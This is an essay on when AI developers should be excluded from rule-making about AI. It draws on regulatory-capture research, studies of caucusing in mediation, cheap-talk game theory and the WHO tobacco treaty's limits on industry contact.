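# When should AI developers be kept out of rooms where their rules are discussed?

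## What it means to keep AI developers out of the room

Governments, international bodies and standards organisations are writing rules for artificial intelligence, and each must decide what role to give AI developers, the companies that build AI models or systems and would have to obey the rules. Existing practice includes examples at both extremes. The Associated Press reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch of the G7 summit in June 2026. By contrast, under the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty adopted in 2008, health officials should deal with the tobacco industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it.

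"The room" can mean several rooms, and developers can be kept out of each one in several ways, so it is a little too early to ask which model suits AI.

### Stages and degrees

Exclusion means barring a party from a stage of rule-making, which has roughly five stages. Rule-makers gather evidence, then deliberate about what it means and which goals matter most. Somebody drafts a text, and people with the authority to decide on it vote or sign. Later, somebody reviews how the rule is working and proposes changes.

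Testifying about how a company's models fail is very different from helping to word the clause that defines failure. Drafting deserves particular suspicion because a small detail can greatly change what a rule does. One expert interviewed on industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) pointed to attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Few members of the public would notice such a change, but it could release a company from its duties altogether.

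At any of these stages the exclusion can be more or less complete:

- The rule-makers bar the developer entirely and take nothing from it.
- The developer may send written evidence and nothing else.
- The developer speaks, answers questions and then leaves.
- The developer sits in as a silent observer.
- The developer meets the rule-makers in a separate room, apart from the other parties.
- The developer takes full part in the discussion and has no vote.

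Forms of exclusion do not rank neatly from harsh to mild. A silent observer has no direct influence but hears who said what, which may worry the other people present more than a speech would. A witness who speaks and leaves can influence the discussion directly but does not hear who says what afterwards.

Written evidence is the most familiar of the six, since American federal agencies use it for most of their rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final version. How much influence commenters have is disputed, so a company limited to written evidence may have almost none or a good deal. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. One analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to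 the binding text. Other studies find that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, do influence final rules.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy means the grounds that people, including those who dislike a rule, have for accepting it as fairly made. Two old principles bear on it. One is the all-affected principle in political philosophy, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The other is the legal maxim that no one should be a judge in their own case.

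An AI law can make a developer delay a product, open its records or pay a large fine. Developers therefore have as good a claim to a hearing as anyone, but their stake in the outcome also makes them poor judges of how heavy the burden should be.

Courts honour both principles. A defendant gives evidence and answers the other side but has no seat in the jury room. Applied to rule-making, this suggests letting developers give evidence but keeping them out of the decision. This arrangement is also compatible with Ramos's complaint about corporate influence in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* (2026). Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues that democracies cannot leave the defence of their values to private companies and need public institutions able to set and enforce rules. Because that argument is about who decides, a company could testify at length before such an institution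 without conflicting with it.

The courtroom comparison is limited because a trial applies an existing rule, while rule-making decides what the rule should be, and nearly everybody has a stake in that decision. Drivers, for example, vote on speed limits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose economic interests AI may threaten, including lawyers, media companies, health care and education, and treats them as a further difficulty for any central AI regulator. A meeting that excluded developers but included all these groups would still be made up of people with a stake in the outcome, so having a stake cannot be the whole case for excluding developers in particular. The better argument is that a handful of companies have a very large stake and also hold much of the evidence others would need to check their claims.

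### Candour

A powerful company's absence can make people more candid about what they know and want. A researcher whose laboratory runs on a developer's grant may say more when that developer is absent, and so may a small firm that rents the developer's models. Fear of consequences has some basis, since *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of the industry retaliating against whistleblowers, researchers and civil-society groups (non-commercial bodies such as rights organisations, unions and consumer associations).

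Direct evidence that people speak more freely when AI developers are absent is harder to find. Wei and colleagues kept their interviews anonymous to get fuller answers, and they approached nobody who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. That was a sensible precaution, but we can't know whether the experts said more because of it, since there was no second set of interviews to compare.

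Keeping developers out of the room also keeps out their staff, including the engineer who would have mentioned over coffee that a proposed safety test does not work. Critics lose the chance to question the company and watch it answer. Companies also have reasons to be guarded in shared meetings, and few will describe a security weakness in front of their competitors. Meeting separately can therefore make both sides franker, but neither hears the other, and everyone depends on whoever carries information between them.

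### Information

When rule-makers exclude a party, they lose what that party knows. With AI developers the loss can be large, because some of the relevant facts are known only inside the company. Until a developer releases a model or gives outsiders access, only its own staff can run it to find out what it does. When a released model misbehaves, the company's logs usually contain the fullest record, while outsiders see only what users publicise. Information about the burden of compliance is also internal, such as how many engineers a testing requirement would occupy and how long it would delay a launch.

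Some of these facts are easier to check than others. A regulator with access can test an unreleased model itself, but a company's estimate of its compliance costs is much harder to verify, and the company has a strong incentive to overstate them.

Writers who disagree about much else agree that rule-makers depend on developers for information. Wei and colleagues worry about industry influence, but still call some industry participation inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators expertise and a view of what is going on. Dickinson (2026), who is sceptical of new technology-specific law, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the knowledge they would need to regulate AI well, and that the large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He proposes legislating less and letting courts apply general law case by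 case. A court hearing a claim about an AI system needs the developer's facts just as much, but it has the advantage of being able to order the company to produce them.

Agencies, too, can have the power to compel information. The tobacco guidelines insist on minimal contact with the industry, but they also require companies to report on production, revenue and lobbying. Compulsion works when regulators know what to ask, but it works badly for learning what comes up only in conversation, such as that a draft definition doesn't fit the way engineers now build the product.

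Inviting developers also doesn't guarantee that they will share what they know. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal consultations related to AI and counted the sources in each. At equal length, comments from government bodies, civil-society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, which mostly cited websites. The finding applies only partly to developers, because "business" in the study covers firms of every kind, and a company describing its own unreleased model would have nothing to cite. Still, it gives some reason to doubt the case for open consultation when that case rests on industry supplying plenty of technical evidence.

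### Regulatory capture

The usual reason for excluding developers despite these drawbacks is fear of regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen without bribery, because officials who mostly hear one side's problems may come to share its outlook.

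Carpenter and Moss set three tests for a claim of capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry acted to bring about the shift and plausibly caused much of it.

A company's support for a rule meets none of these tests. Suppose a large developer supports compulsory safety testing. The testing may burden smaller rivals with costs and may also protect the public, and the developer's support does not show which effect persuaded legislators. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, argues that scholars have often found a correlation between what an industry wanted and what it got, but have seldom ruled out ordinary representation or a coincidence of interests.

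The editors' best example of careless inference is a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because the commission would lean more toward the railways' view as it got older. The letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture occurred.

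AI policy makes the first test especially hard to pass. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 goals across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. At the time, in early 2024, most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory established firms seek strict rules to keep newcomers out.

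Birhane and colleagues are far more alarmed. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles and concluded that policymakers should treat the matter as an emergency. The count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two people who independently labelled each article often disagreed. Before discussing their labels, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. More importantly, Birhane and colleagues counted tactics and arguments, such as lobbying, private meetings and hype, and did not try to measure how much capture resulted. Their study partly meets the third of the Carpenter and Moss tests and does not settle the other two.

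Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence has made a rule less useful but the public is still better off than with no rule. They call it strong when the public would gain from scrapping the rule or starting over. An exclusion that deprives regulators of much of their information might be justified if capture is strong but not if it is weak.

### Proxies

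Excluding an AI developer from a meeting keeps out its employees, but a proxy can still present the company's position. Proxies include trade associations, consultancies, funded experts and friendly governments.

Much of the industry's influence seems to work this way, or at least not to require a seat in the room. When Wei and colleagues asked about industry influence in the United States, the channels that came up most often were agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). Of these, only advocacy plainly requires the company's own people to be in the meeting.

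Trade associations are the most visible proxies. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, they cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of businesses and government sources at about 2.3 times. The researchers suggest that firms speak informally while their associations make legal arguments to the regulator. A committee that bars the firms but admits their association has excluded little. Other routes are harder to see. Birhane and colleagues list organising smaller firms to oppose a rule, funding research, and hiring former officials. Tobacco policy has the same problem, so the Norwegian government's guide *Limiting interactions with the tobacco industry* tells officials to stay mindful of disguised connections.

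Rule-makers who look for AI companies' proxies may mistake people who agree with a company for its agents. An economist, for example, may oppose a licensing scheme because it is a bad scheme. Rule-makers can look instead for conflicts of interest, which are private stakes that could distort someone's judgement in a public role, whether or not they actually do. Screening people on that basis is workable, but AI companies fund a good deal of AI research and control much of the data and computing power behind it, so a strict screen will also remove many of the people who understand the subject.

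### Comparing one closed room with another

Two cases of exclusion may have little in common. To compare them, one needs to know who was absent, from which stage, who decided this, how the absent party's knowledge still reached the discussion, and what changed in the result. Attendance lists, minutes and published submissions will often answer the first four questions. The fifth is much harder because it depends on what would have happened if the companies had taken part. Governments willing to exclude companies may have wanted a strict rule to begin with, in which case the rule's strictness is little evidence of what the exclusion did. Successive drafts help where they exist, because they show the text before and after the companies had access to it. Where only the final text survives, an observer can report that a company was absent and what the rule says, but has to be careful about claiming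 that one caused the other.

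## Mediation: separate private meetings with each side

A mediator is a neutral person who helps people in a dispute look for a settlement but has no power to impose one. Mediators regularly ask each party in turn to leave the room so they can meet privately with the other, in what is called a caucus. This is a mild form of exclusion, since each party misses some of the deliberation but not the decision. It is also unusually well observed, because researchers have sat in on ordinary disputes and counted what people said when the other side could hear them and when it couldn't.

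### What happens in a caucus

A mediation usually opens with a joint session. The mediator explains the ground rules, each side gives its account, and the mediator tries to work out what they disagree about. If the talk stalls or turns hostile, the mediator may call a caucus. One side waits outside while the mediator asks the other what it wants, what it could accept and what it expects to happen if there is no deal. Then the sides swap places.

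The mediator now knows things about each party that the other does not. Under the usual rule, the mediator may repeat only what a party has agreed to share, but can raise an idea without saying whose it was. Suppose a tenant who owes $2,000 says privately that she could pay $1,500 by the end of the month. With her permission, the mediator can ask the landlord whether $1,500 this month would settle the matter, as if the figure were the mediator's own idea. If the landlord refuses, the tenant has not visibly conceded anything. If the landlord is interested, the mediator brings both sides back together to work out the details, and either can still decline to sign.

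In *How the Wise Use of Caucusing in Mediation Can Promote Elegant Resolutions*, Otting recalls feeling conflicted as a new mediator when returning to the main session after hearing each person's opinions, concerns and limits in private.

In *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988) attribute the benefits of a caucus, a private meeting between the mediator and one side, to the other side's absence. Without an opponent there to provoke them, people can vent and then calm down. They can more safely admit a weak point or reveal their bottom line, the worst deal they would accept, because the opponent can't hear them. The mediator can also sympathise with them or press them for a concession without the opponent watching, whereas either would look like bias in a joint session. And people alone with the mediator can't wait for someone else to propose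 a solution.

A caucus can also protect a weaker party. In private, the mediator can encourage that party to hold out against a one-sided deal without alienating the stronger side. Enclave deliberation, in which disadvantaged people talk apart from more powerful ones, has a similar purpose.

### Why some mediators refuse to caucus

Some mediators keep everyone in the same room throughout, even when people shout, partly because private meetings, or caucuses, give the mediator power. Only the mediator sees how both sides feel and behave, so the mediator can steer the outcome, and neither side can check the mediator's account of the other. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *The Case for Private Caucus* acknowledges this objection, along with the complaint that caucusing tends to reduce a conversation to a series of offers. A landlord who might change course after hearing the tenant describe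 losing a job may not budge when the mediator says in a caucus that the tenant is "having difficulties."

A related complaint, made in the Columbia University School of Professional Studies' *Coaching in Caucus*, is that mediators use these meetings to intervene, for example by testing whether people's proposals are realistic, without necessarily helping them get better at negotiating for themselves.

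Welton and colleagues favour caucusing but identify further dangers. When one side is out of the room, it can't correct the other's false statements, and a forceful party may win the mediator over. The side that is waiting may spend the time with friends who tell them they are right. A mediator who calls a caucus too early can break up a joint discussion that was starting to work.

### What the observers found

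Welton and colleagues observed 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York. The parties were mostly neighbours, relatives, workmates and former lovers who had fallen out over things like money, property and visits to children. Two observers sorted each turn of speech into categories such as "proposes a new idea" or "asks a hostile question". The recording device ran out of memory during two hearings. In 32 of the other 49, the mediator called a caucus and met privately with each side.

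The researchers had complete records of the disputants' speech for 27 of those 32 hearings, so they could compare how people talked in joint session and in private:

| Share of disputants' turns that included | Joint session | Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Information of any kind | 48% | 55% |
| A new idea for a settlement | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| A hostile question | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Praise of oneself | 3.2% | 6.7% |
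| An attack on the other's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |

People gave more information in private, and the gap was widest in the last third of the hearings (54% against 33%), when the parties in joint session had largely stopped explaining themselves. They also praised themselves and attacked each other's character about twice as often. Criticism of the other side's behaviour was much more common but rose less, from 11% of turns to 15%. The researchers thought many of these remarks were probably not fully truthful, but they couldn't check.

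The study is decent evidence that people talk differently in private and weaker evidence that they admit more. The observers recorded whether someone gave information but not what kind, so admitting a bottom line counted the same as giving the date of an argument. The researchers also tested five measures of problem-solving together, to guard against a chance result on any one of them, and the combined difference between private and joint sessions fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

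Mediators also behaved differently in private. In joint sessions they spoke favourably of the two sides' positions about equally often, but in caucus they spoke favourably of the complainant's position about three times as often as the respondent's, whichever side was present. That result also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the same pattern would be worrying in an official who meets interested parties one at a time.

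Whether caucusing helps people settle is harder to establish, because mediators tend to caucus when things are going badly. In the hearings that later included a caucus, disputants argued their own case during the opening third about twice as often as in the hearings that did not. Comparing settlement rates therefore means comparing harder cases with easier ones. *Antecedents and Characteristics of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and colleagues, 1992) followed up with observations and interviews from 73 cases at two centres, and found no relationship between caucusing and either the likelihood of agreement or the quality of the outcome. A simple comparison could have hidden a small benefit in difficult disputes.

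Maryland's courts later sponsored two studies that tried to account for how difficult each dispute was. The researchers recorded how hostile the dispute had been (for example, whether anyone had called the police), what people thought before the session, and how they behaved during it. Holding these factors constant, they tested whether people who spent a larger share of their session in caucus came away with different views.

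The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covers 116 cases, many of them small claims and landlord–tenant disputes, in which the parties tried mediation or a similar settlement meeting on the day of their trial. About half the cases settled, and time in caucus had no significant effect on whether they did. But the more of the session the 269 participants spent in caucus, the more they felt that the mediator had controlled the decisions, pressed them to agree and kept important topics from being discussed. They were also less satisfied with the process and the result, and left feeling more powerless. Caucusing made no detectable difference to whether they thought the mediator had listened to them and respected them.

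Cases with more caucusing were also more likely to return to court within a year because someone wanted the outcome enforced. Spending an extra tenth of the session in caucus was associated with an estimated 1.8 times the odds of returning. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.8.

Separated parents reacted differently. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016) covers 134 custody cases and 270 parents. More time in caucus made parents more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. It also made them feel more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe they could work things out with the other parent. The researchers found no effect on agreement, satisfaction or anything they measured months later.

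In the custody cases, private meetings improved people's relations with the mediator but made them less hopeful about dealing with the other side. An official who spends weeks in friendly, separate meetings with AI developers and their critics might mistake that goodwill for progress between the two groups.

The Maryland studies offer little support for the idea that caucusing increases disclosure. Both teams asked participants whether the underlying issues had come out and whether they had become clearer about what they wanted, then combined the answers into one score. Time in caucus made no significant difference to that score in either setting. But the score measures what participants felt had emerged, and a mediator may have learned a good deal in private that the other party never heard.

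Neither study provides much evidence about heavy use of caucuses, because they took up an average of only 8% of the session in the trial-day cases and 2% in the custody cases. The results depend on the minority of sessions with a lot of private talk, and mediators may have called caucuses for reasons the questionnaires didn't capture. Lawyers attended only 10 of the 116 trial-day sessions and none of the custody sessions, whereas a large company would rarely negotiate without them. Even after the Maryland research, RSI, an American organisation that studies court mediation, considered the effect of caucusing in civil cases unknown.

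The timing of private meetings may matter more than how much they are used. *Caucus with Care* (Swaab and Brett, 2007) studied private meetings held before the joint session in labour and family disputes. These meetings made settlement more likely and reduced personal conflict afterwards, especially when mediators used them to build trust. Mediators who used them to push a settlement proposal got more conflict and no more settlements. Private meetings called partway through had a much weaker effect and reduced personal conflict only in the family cases. If these findings apply to rule-making at all, they favour meeting developers separately at the start to hear their concerns, rather than near the end to bargain over the text.

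### When a second listener helps and when it hurts

Privacy evidently makes it easier both to admit things and to exaggerate. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a simple model of when to expect each. "Cheap talk" is an economist's term for statements that take no money or effort to make, do not bind the speaker and cannot be verified.

In the model, a speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, and two listeners, Q and R, do not. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants to take the one that fits the true state. If Q takes the fitting action, the speaker gains v₁ in state 1 or v₂ in state 2. If R does, the speaker gains w₁ or w₂. A listener who takes the wrong action brings the speaker nothing. Any of the four numbers can be negative, in which case the speaker would prefer that listener to be mistaken in that state.

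When the speaker is alone with Q and state 1 is true, telling the truth brings v₁ and a successful lie brings 0, so the speaker tells the truth if v₁ is at least 0. By the same reasoning, honesty in state 2 requires v₂ to be at least 0. Both conditions have to hold, because Q has no reason to believe "state 1" from someone who would say it in either state. Private honesty with R likewise requires w₁ and w₂ to be at least 0. In public, both listeners hear the same statement, so the speaker adds the payoffs from each and is honest if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least 0.

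Two sets of invented numbers show how much can turn on who is listening:

| Payoffs | Who is listening | Truth in state 1 | Truth in state 2 | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = (3, 1), w = (1, −4) | Q alone | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| | R alone | 1 | −4 | No |
| | Both | 4 | −3 | No |
| v = (3, −1), w = (−2, 2) | Q alone | 3 | −1 | No |
| | R alone | −2 | 2 | No |
| | Both | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The upper set could describe an AI developer that has found a security flaw in its model. In state 1 it has fixed the flaw, and in state 2 the flaw is still open. Q is a regulator, and R is the outside world, including hackers. The developer gains in both states if the regulator knows the truth, since the regulator will stop worrying about a fixed flaw and may help contain an open one. If hackers learn of an open flaw, the developer loses 4.

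The developer tells the truth when it meets the regulator alone. In public, admitting to an open flaw gives it a payoff of 1 − 4 = −3, while a believed claim to have fixed the flaw gives it 0. The developer would therefore announce a fix whether or not it had made one, and nobody, including the regulator, would learn anything. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the presence of one listener prevents honest communication with the other. They suggest that treaty negotiators who speak only in public can be reduced to posturing in the same way.

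The lower set fits one of Farrell and Gibbons's own examples, a firm that deals with a credit-rating agency (Q) and a trade union (R). The firm is prospering in state 1 and struggling in state 2. It always wants a high rating and modest wage demands, so in private it would tell the agency that business is good and the union that business is bad, whatever the truth. Neither could believe it. If both are present, a prospering firm that tells the truth gains 3 from the agency and loses 2 to the union, while a struggling firm that does so loses 1 with the agency and gains 2 from the union. Honesty is worth a net 1 in either state and lying is worth 0, so the firm tells the truth, an effect called mutual discipline.

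A developer could easily be in the firm's position, tempted to tell a regulator that a testing rule would be ruinously expensive and investors that it would cost almost nothing. Requiring the developer to give both the same figure could be more useful than a confidential briefing.

If v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂ are all at least 0, their sums are too, so a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together. In the model, therefore, privacy helps only when there is somebody the speaker would otherwise mislead. A company that asks for a closed meeting can reasonably be expected to say who that is. Hackers are a good answer and competitors sometimes are, but the people the rule should protect are a much worse one.

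A company's preference for private meetings also doesn't show that it will be candid in them. Suppose that when the firm says nothing, the rating agency assumes it is prospering and the union assumes it is struggling. The firm then gets 3 by keeping quiet when it is prospering and 2 when it is struggling, compared with 1 for telling the truth in public. Farrell and Gibbons expect that a speaker in this position may refuse to talk in public but happily make private statements that convey no information.

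Some of this depends on how simple the model is. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed for three types of speaker and found cases in which private talk with the listeners is informative but no public statement is credible, so the rule about adding up does not always hold. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) uses a different and more general model, in which a speaker who can inform both listeners privately can always inform them publicly too. The basic idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second listener changed communication between the speaker and the first.

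Regulators also have options that the model leaves out. They can inspect records, punish false statements and remember who misled them last time. Each gives a company a reason to be honest regardless of who else is in the room.

### Where the comparison with rule-making breaks down

Mediators who meet privately with one side normally do the same with the other. Regulators can also meet developers separately, as in the company-only workshops for the European Union's AI code of practice, but they don't have to offer anyone else an equivalent. If they don't, developers can give their account of a disputed fact to the people drafting the rules, and nobody with a different account gets the same chance. Rule-making also involves far more than two sides, and much of the affected public will never send a representative to any meeting.

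Parties to a mediation can also reject the result. In the Maryland trial-day programme, people who could not agree went back to the courtroom for their trial. This limits the harm a misled mediator can do, because a party who finds that the proposed deal relies on a false claim can turn the deal down. Citizens cannot turn down a regulation, and neither can a developer, except by winning a court case or leaving the market.

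Developers' lack of a veto over the rules also affects their candour. A tenant can tell a mediator her bottom line because the mediator has no power to hold her to it. But if a developer tells a regulator that it could afford twice as much safety testing as the draft requires, the regulator can double the requirement. A sensible company will therefore keep that figure to itself, even in a private meeting. It may still speak freely about security flaws or a test that doesn't work, where its interests are closer to the regulator's.

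A closer equivalent to a caucus would be a meeting with a go-between who has no authority over the text. That person could pass on what each side says without attribution and let the other side correct factual claims before anyone drafts a clause based on them. A version of the objection raised by no-caucus mediators would still apply, because rule-makers would be relying on one person's account of what the companies had said.

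## The tobacco treaty: shutting an industry out of policymaking

Under the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties, governments try to keep the tobacco industry out of health policymaking permanently. This goes further than mediation, where each side leaves the room only for a while.

Article 5.3 of the treaty, a single sentence, requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, in accordance with national law, but does not specify how. In 2008 the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's member governments, adopted guidelines for doing so. Unlike the article, the guidelines are recommendations and not binding, though governments should follow them as far as their own laws allow.

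### What governments may and may not do

The guidelines, reprinted in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013), start from the principle that the interests of the tobacco industry and of public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable" conflict. If that is right, no compromise is possible, and meeting the industry to look for one can only do harm. The guidelines therefore limit contact to what is strictly necessary. When officials do meet a tobacco company, they should do so in public if possible, for instance at a hearing, and publish a record.

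Governments should not form partnerships or voluntary agreements with the tobacco industry. They should also reject codes of conduct that companies offer in place of law, and any bill that a company has drafted or helped to draft. They should not let anyone who works for the industry, or for an organisation that furthers its interests, sit on a body that sets tobacco policy or join a delegation to the treaty's conferences. Officials should declare and give up any direct stake in the industry. All of this applies equally to state-owned companies, which is important because the Chinese government owns the world's largest cigarette maker.

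Companies can still speak at public hearings, send written comments to open consultations, and sue. Several of them challenged Australia's law on plain cigarette packets in the country's High Court and lost in 2012. But governments should keep the industry out of the deliberation, the drafting and the decision.

### Why governments accepted the claim

The treaty shuts the industry out partly because of what it sells. Cigarettes are addictive and, when used as intended, kill a large share of long-term smokers. A health ministry wants fewer people to smoke and a cigarette company wants to sell more cigarettes, so their interests conflict, at least over cigarettes.

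The companies were also shut out because of how they had behaved. For decades they publicly disputed that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive, while their own researchers were telling them otherwise. Outsiders could prove this because lawsuits in the United States, above all one that Minnesota settled in 1998, forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. After an expert committee studied such documents, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared that the industry had spent years deliberately trying to undermine the public health work of governments and WHO. In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the leading cigarette companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

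When governments adopted the guidelines two years later, they had the memos as evidence of bad faith and did not have to infer it from the fact that a policy suited the industry. Few accusations of industry interference have evidence this good.

If cigarette companies are kept out of policymaking because of their product, even an honest one should stay out. But if the reason is their deceit, a company could in principle regain access by opening its files and behaving well for long enough. The guidelines mention both reasons, but they base the principle of irreconcilable conflict on the product and give the industry no way to regain access. Governments later reaffirmed the principle at their conference in Panama, according to Health Policy Watch's *Tobacco Conference of Parties Adopts New Decision on Curbing Environmental Impacts* (2024).

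### Who gets into the conferences

The governments usually meet every two years, and international bodies and non-governmental organisations can apply to attend as observers. WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025) excludes any organisation that has taken tobacco money or has a vested interest in the industry. A non-governmental organisation must also work in more than one country, and its aims must conform with "the spirit, purpose and principles of the Convention". A group of independent economists who thought the treaty misguided could fail that last condition even if it had no ties to the tobacco industry.

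Eight non-governmental organisations applied in 2025. The conference's steering committee recommended accepting one and rejecting the other seven, which included the Turkish Green Crescent Society and No More Butts. The committee's paper lists five possible grounds for rejection without saying which applied to whom, so a reader can't tell a suspected front group from a charity that works in only one country.

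Governments have also turned away bodies that might have been useful. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, applied in 2012. Tobacco Tactics' *History of Interference during COP and MOP* recounts that it had accepted a donation from Philip Morris International to promote the industry's preferred system for tracking cigarette packs. Governments were discussing such systems at the time as part of a new agreement on smuggling. They rejected INTERPOL at the 2014 conference in Moscow, and none spoke in its favour.

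That last detail comes from an email that Koddermann (2014), then an executive at Philip Morris International, sent round after the first day. In the same email, Koddermann explained why the conference removed the public, who had been watching from a gallery. Australia proposed that anyone wanting a public badge sign a declaration of having no ties to the industry. Other delegations, including the European Union, Kenya and Brazil, replied that nobody could verify the declarations, and wanted all members of the public excluded for the rest of the conference. Nobody objected, and the people in the gallery had to leave.

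The worry had some basis. A campaigner told Medical Xpress (2014) that industry staff took almost all the public places and spent their days lobbying delegates in the corridors. But the remedy removed everyone else too, and it was not very effective against the industry. One lobbyist gave a lunch for eight journalists he had chosen. A group financed by the four biggest cigarette makers had held its own conference in Moscow the day before and invited all the delegates. Koddermann's email also describes the afternoon session, held after the public had left, and gives the number of delegations, out of 133 registered, that had brought officials from ministries such as finance, trade and agriculture.

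The next day the conference removed the press too and promptly passed "the world's first ever global tax", according to a columnist for The Washington Times (2014) who was there. The delegates had actually adopted non-binding guidelines on tobacco taxation, but with reporters outside, there were fewer accounts to counter the hostile one than there should have been. Japan Tobacco International (JTI) complained of hidden agendas in *WHO FCTC Throws out Public at Moscow Meeting* (2014), a complaint that closing the meeting had made easy to make.

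Screening governments proved much harder than screening the public. WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018) records that governments at the 2016 conference could not agree on whether to bar delegates with industry ties, or even on whether to ask delegates to sign a declaration of interests. They eventually reached a weak compromise. Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021) explains that each government must state, in whatever form it likes, that it observed Article 5.3 when choosing its delegation. The conference therefore vets non-voting observers more strictly than voting delegates.

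Corporate Accountability (2018), a campaign group, wanted to abolish the public badge and have academics attend through accredited organisations. Governments have done part of this. WHO FCTC's *Amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2024) defines an "open" session as one for governments, observers and, normally, accredited journalists, which excludes the public. The amendments also require the secretariat to stream plenary meetings live unless governments decide otherwise. A webcast looks like a better answer to the trouble in Moscow, because it lets the public watch without giving anyone the chance to corner a delegate in a corridor. However, it does not cover the committees, where delegates debate the substance.

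### Geneva, November 2025

By the 2025 conference, the industry's own staff were supposed to be kept out, but complaints about its influence and about secrecy were as loud as ever. allAfrica's *Closed Doors at COP FCTC* (2025) reported critics as saying that most sessions were closed to independent scientists and journalists. (The news site lists Philip Morris's science arm as a partner.) The formal rules, set out in WHO FCTC's *Information for media* (2025), were less strict: sessions are public unless governments vote to restrict them, and accredited journalists can attend open ones. The secretariat also published a list of participants, although WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 3* (2025) marks some draft decisions as restricted.

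*‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that representatives of 160 parties called for stronger rules on pollution from tobacco products, legal liability for the damage the industry causes, and a ban on tobacco and vaping on United Nations premises. The decisions on pollution and liability are not binding. A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed, as did a proposal on disclosing what tobacco products contain.

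The worst argument was over nicotine addiction and newer products such as e-cigarettes. Brazil proposed encouraging governments to take further measures against addiction. Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival text closer to the industry's view that the newer products help smokers quit. After many hours, the governments postponed the subject to 2027.

Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public health organisation, blamed an "unprecedented level of industry interference" and said the make-up of the delegations was getting out of control. In its closing statement, GATC (2025), an alliance of anti-tobacco groups, said only that delegates had not reached consensus in the time available. Both accounts could be right. When a conference works by consensus, a few sympathetic governments can block what most others want, which gives the industry a strong reason to cultivate them. In October the treaty's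 secretariat had urged governments to stay vigilant, and SEATCA's *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations* lists attempts to place sympathetic people in national delegations among the industry's methods.

Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* cites a Honduran government webpage that openly describes a meeting with the private sector to coordinate the country's position for Geneva. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International attended, and the government expected written contributions afterwards. It is hard to see how the meeting was strictly necessary for regulating the companies.

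Brazil's case makes it harder to infer influence from lobbying. Tobacco organisations there lobbied the national commission that deals with the treaty, and a group of their representatives travelled to Geneva with sympathetic members of parliament. The conference refused them entry, so they met several times with Brazil's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Yet Brazil's delegation proposed the stricter text on nicotine.

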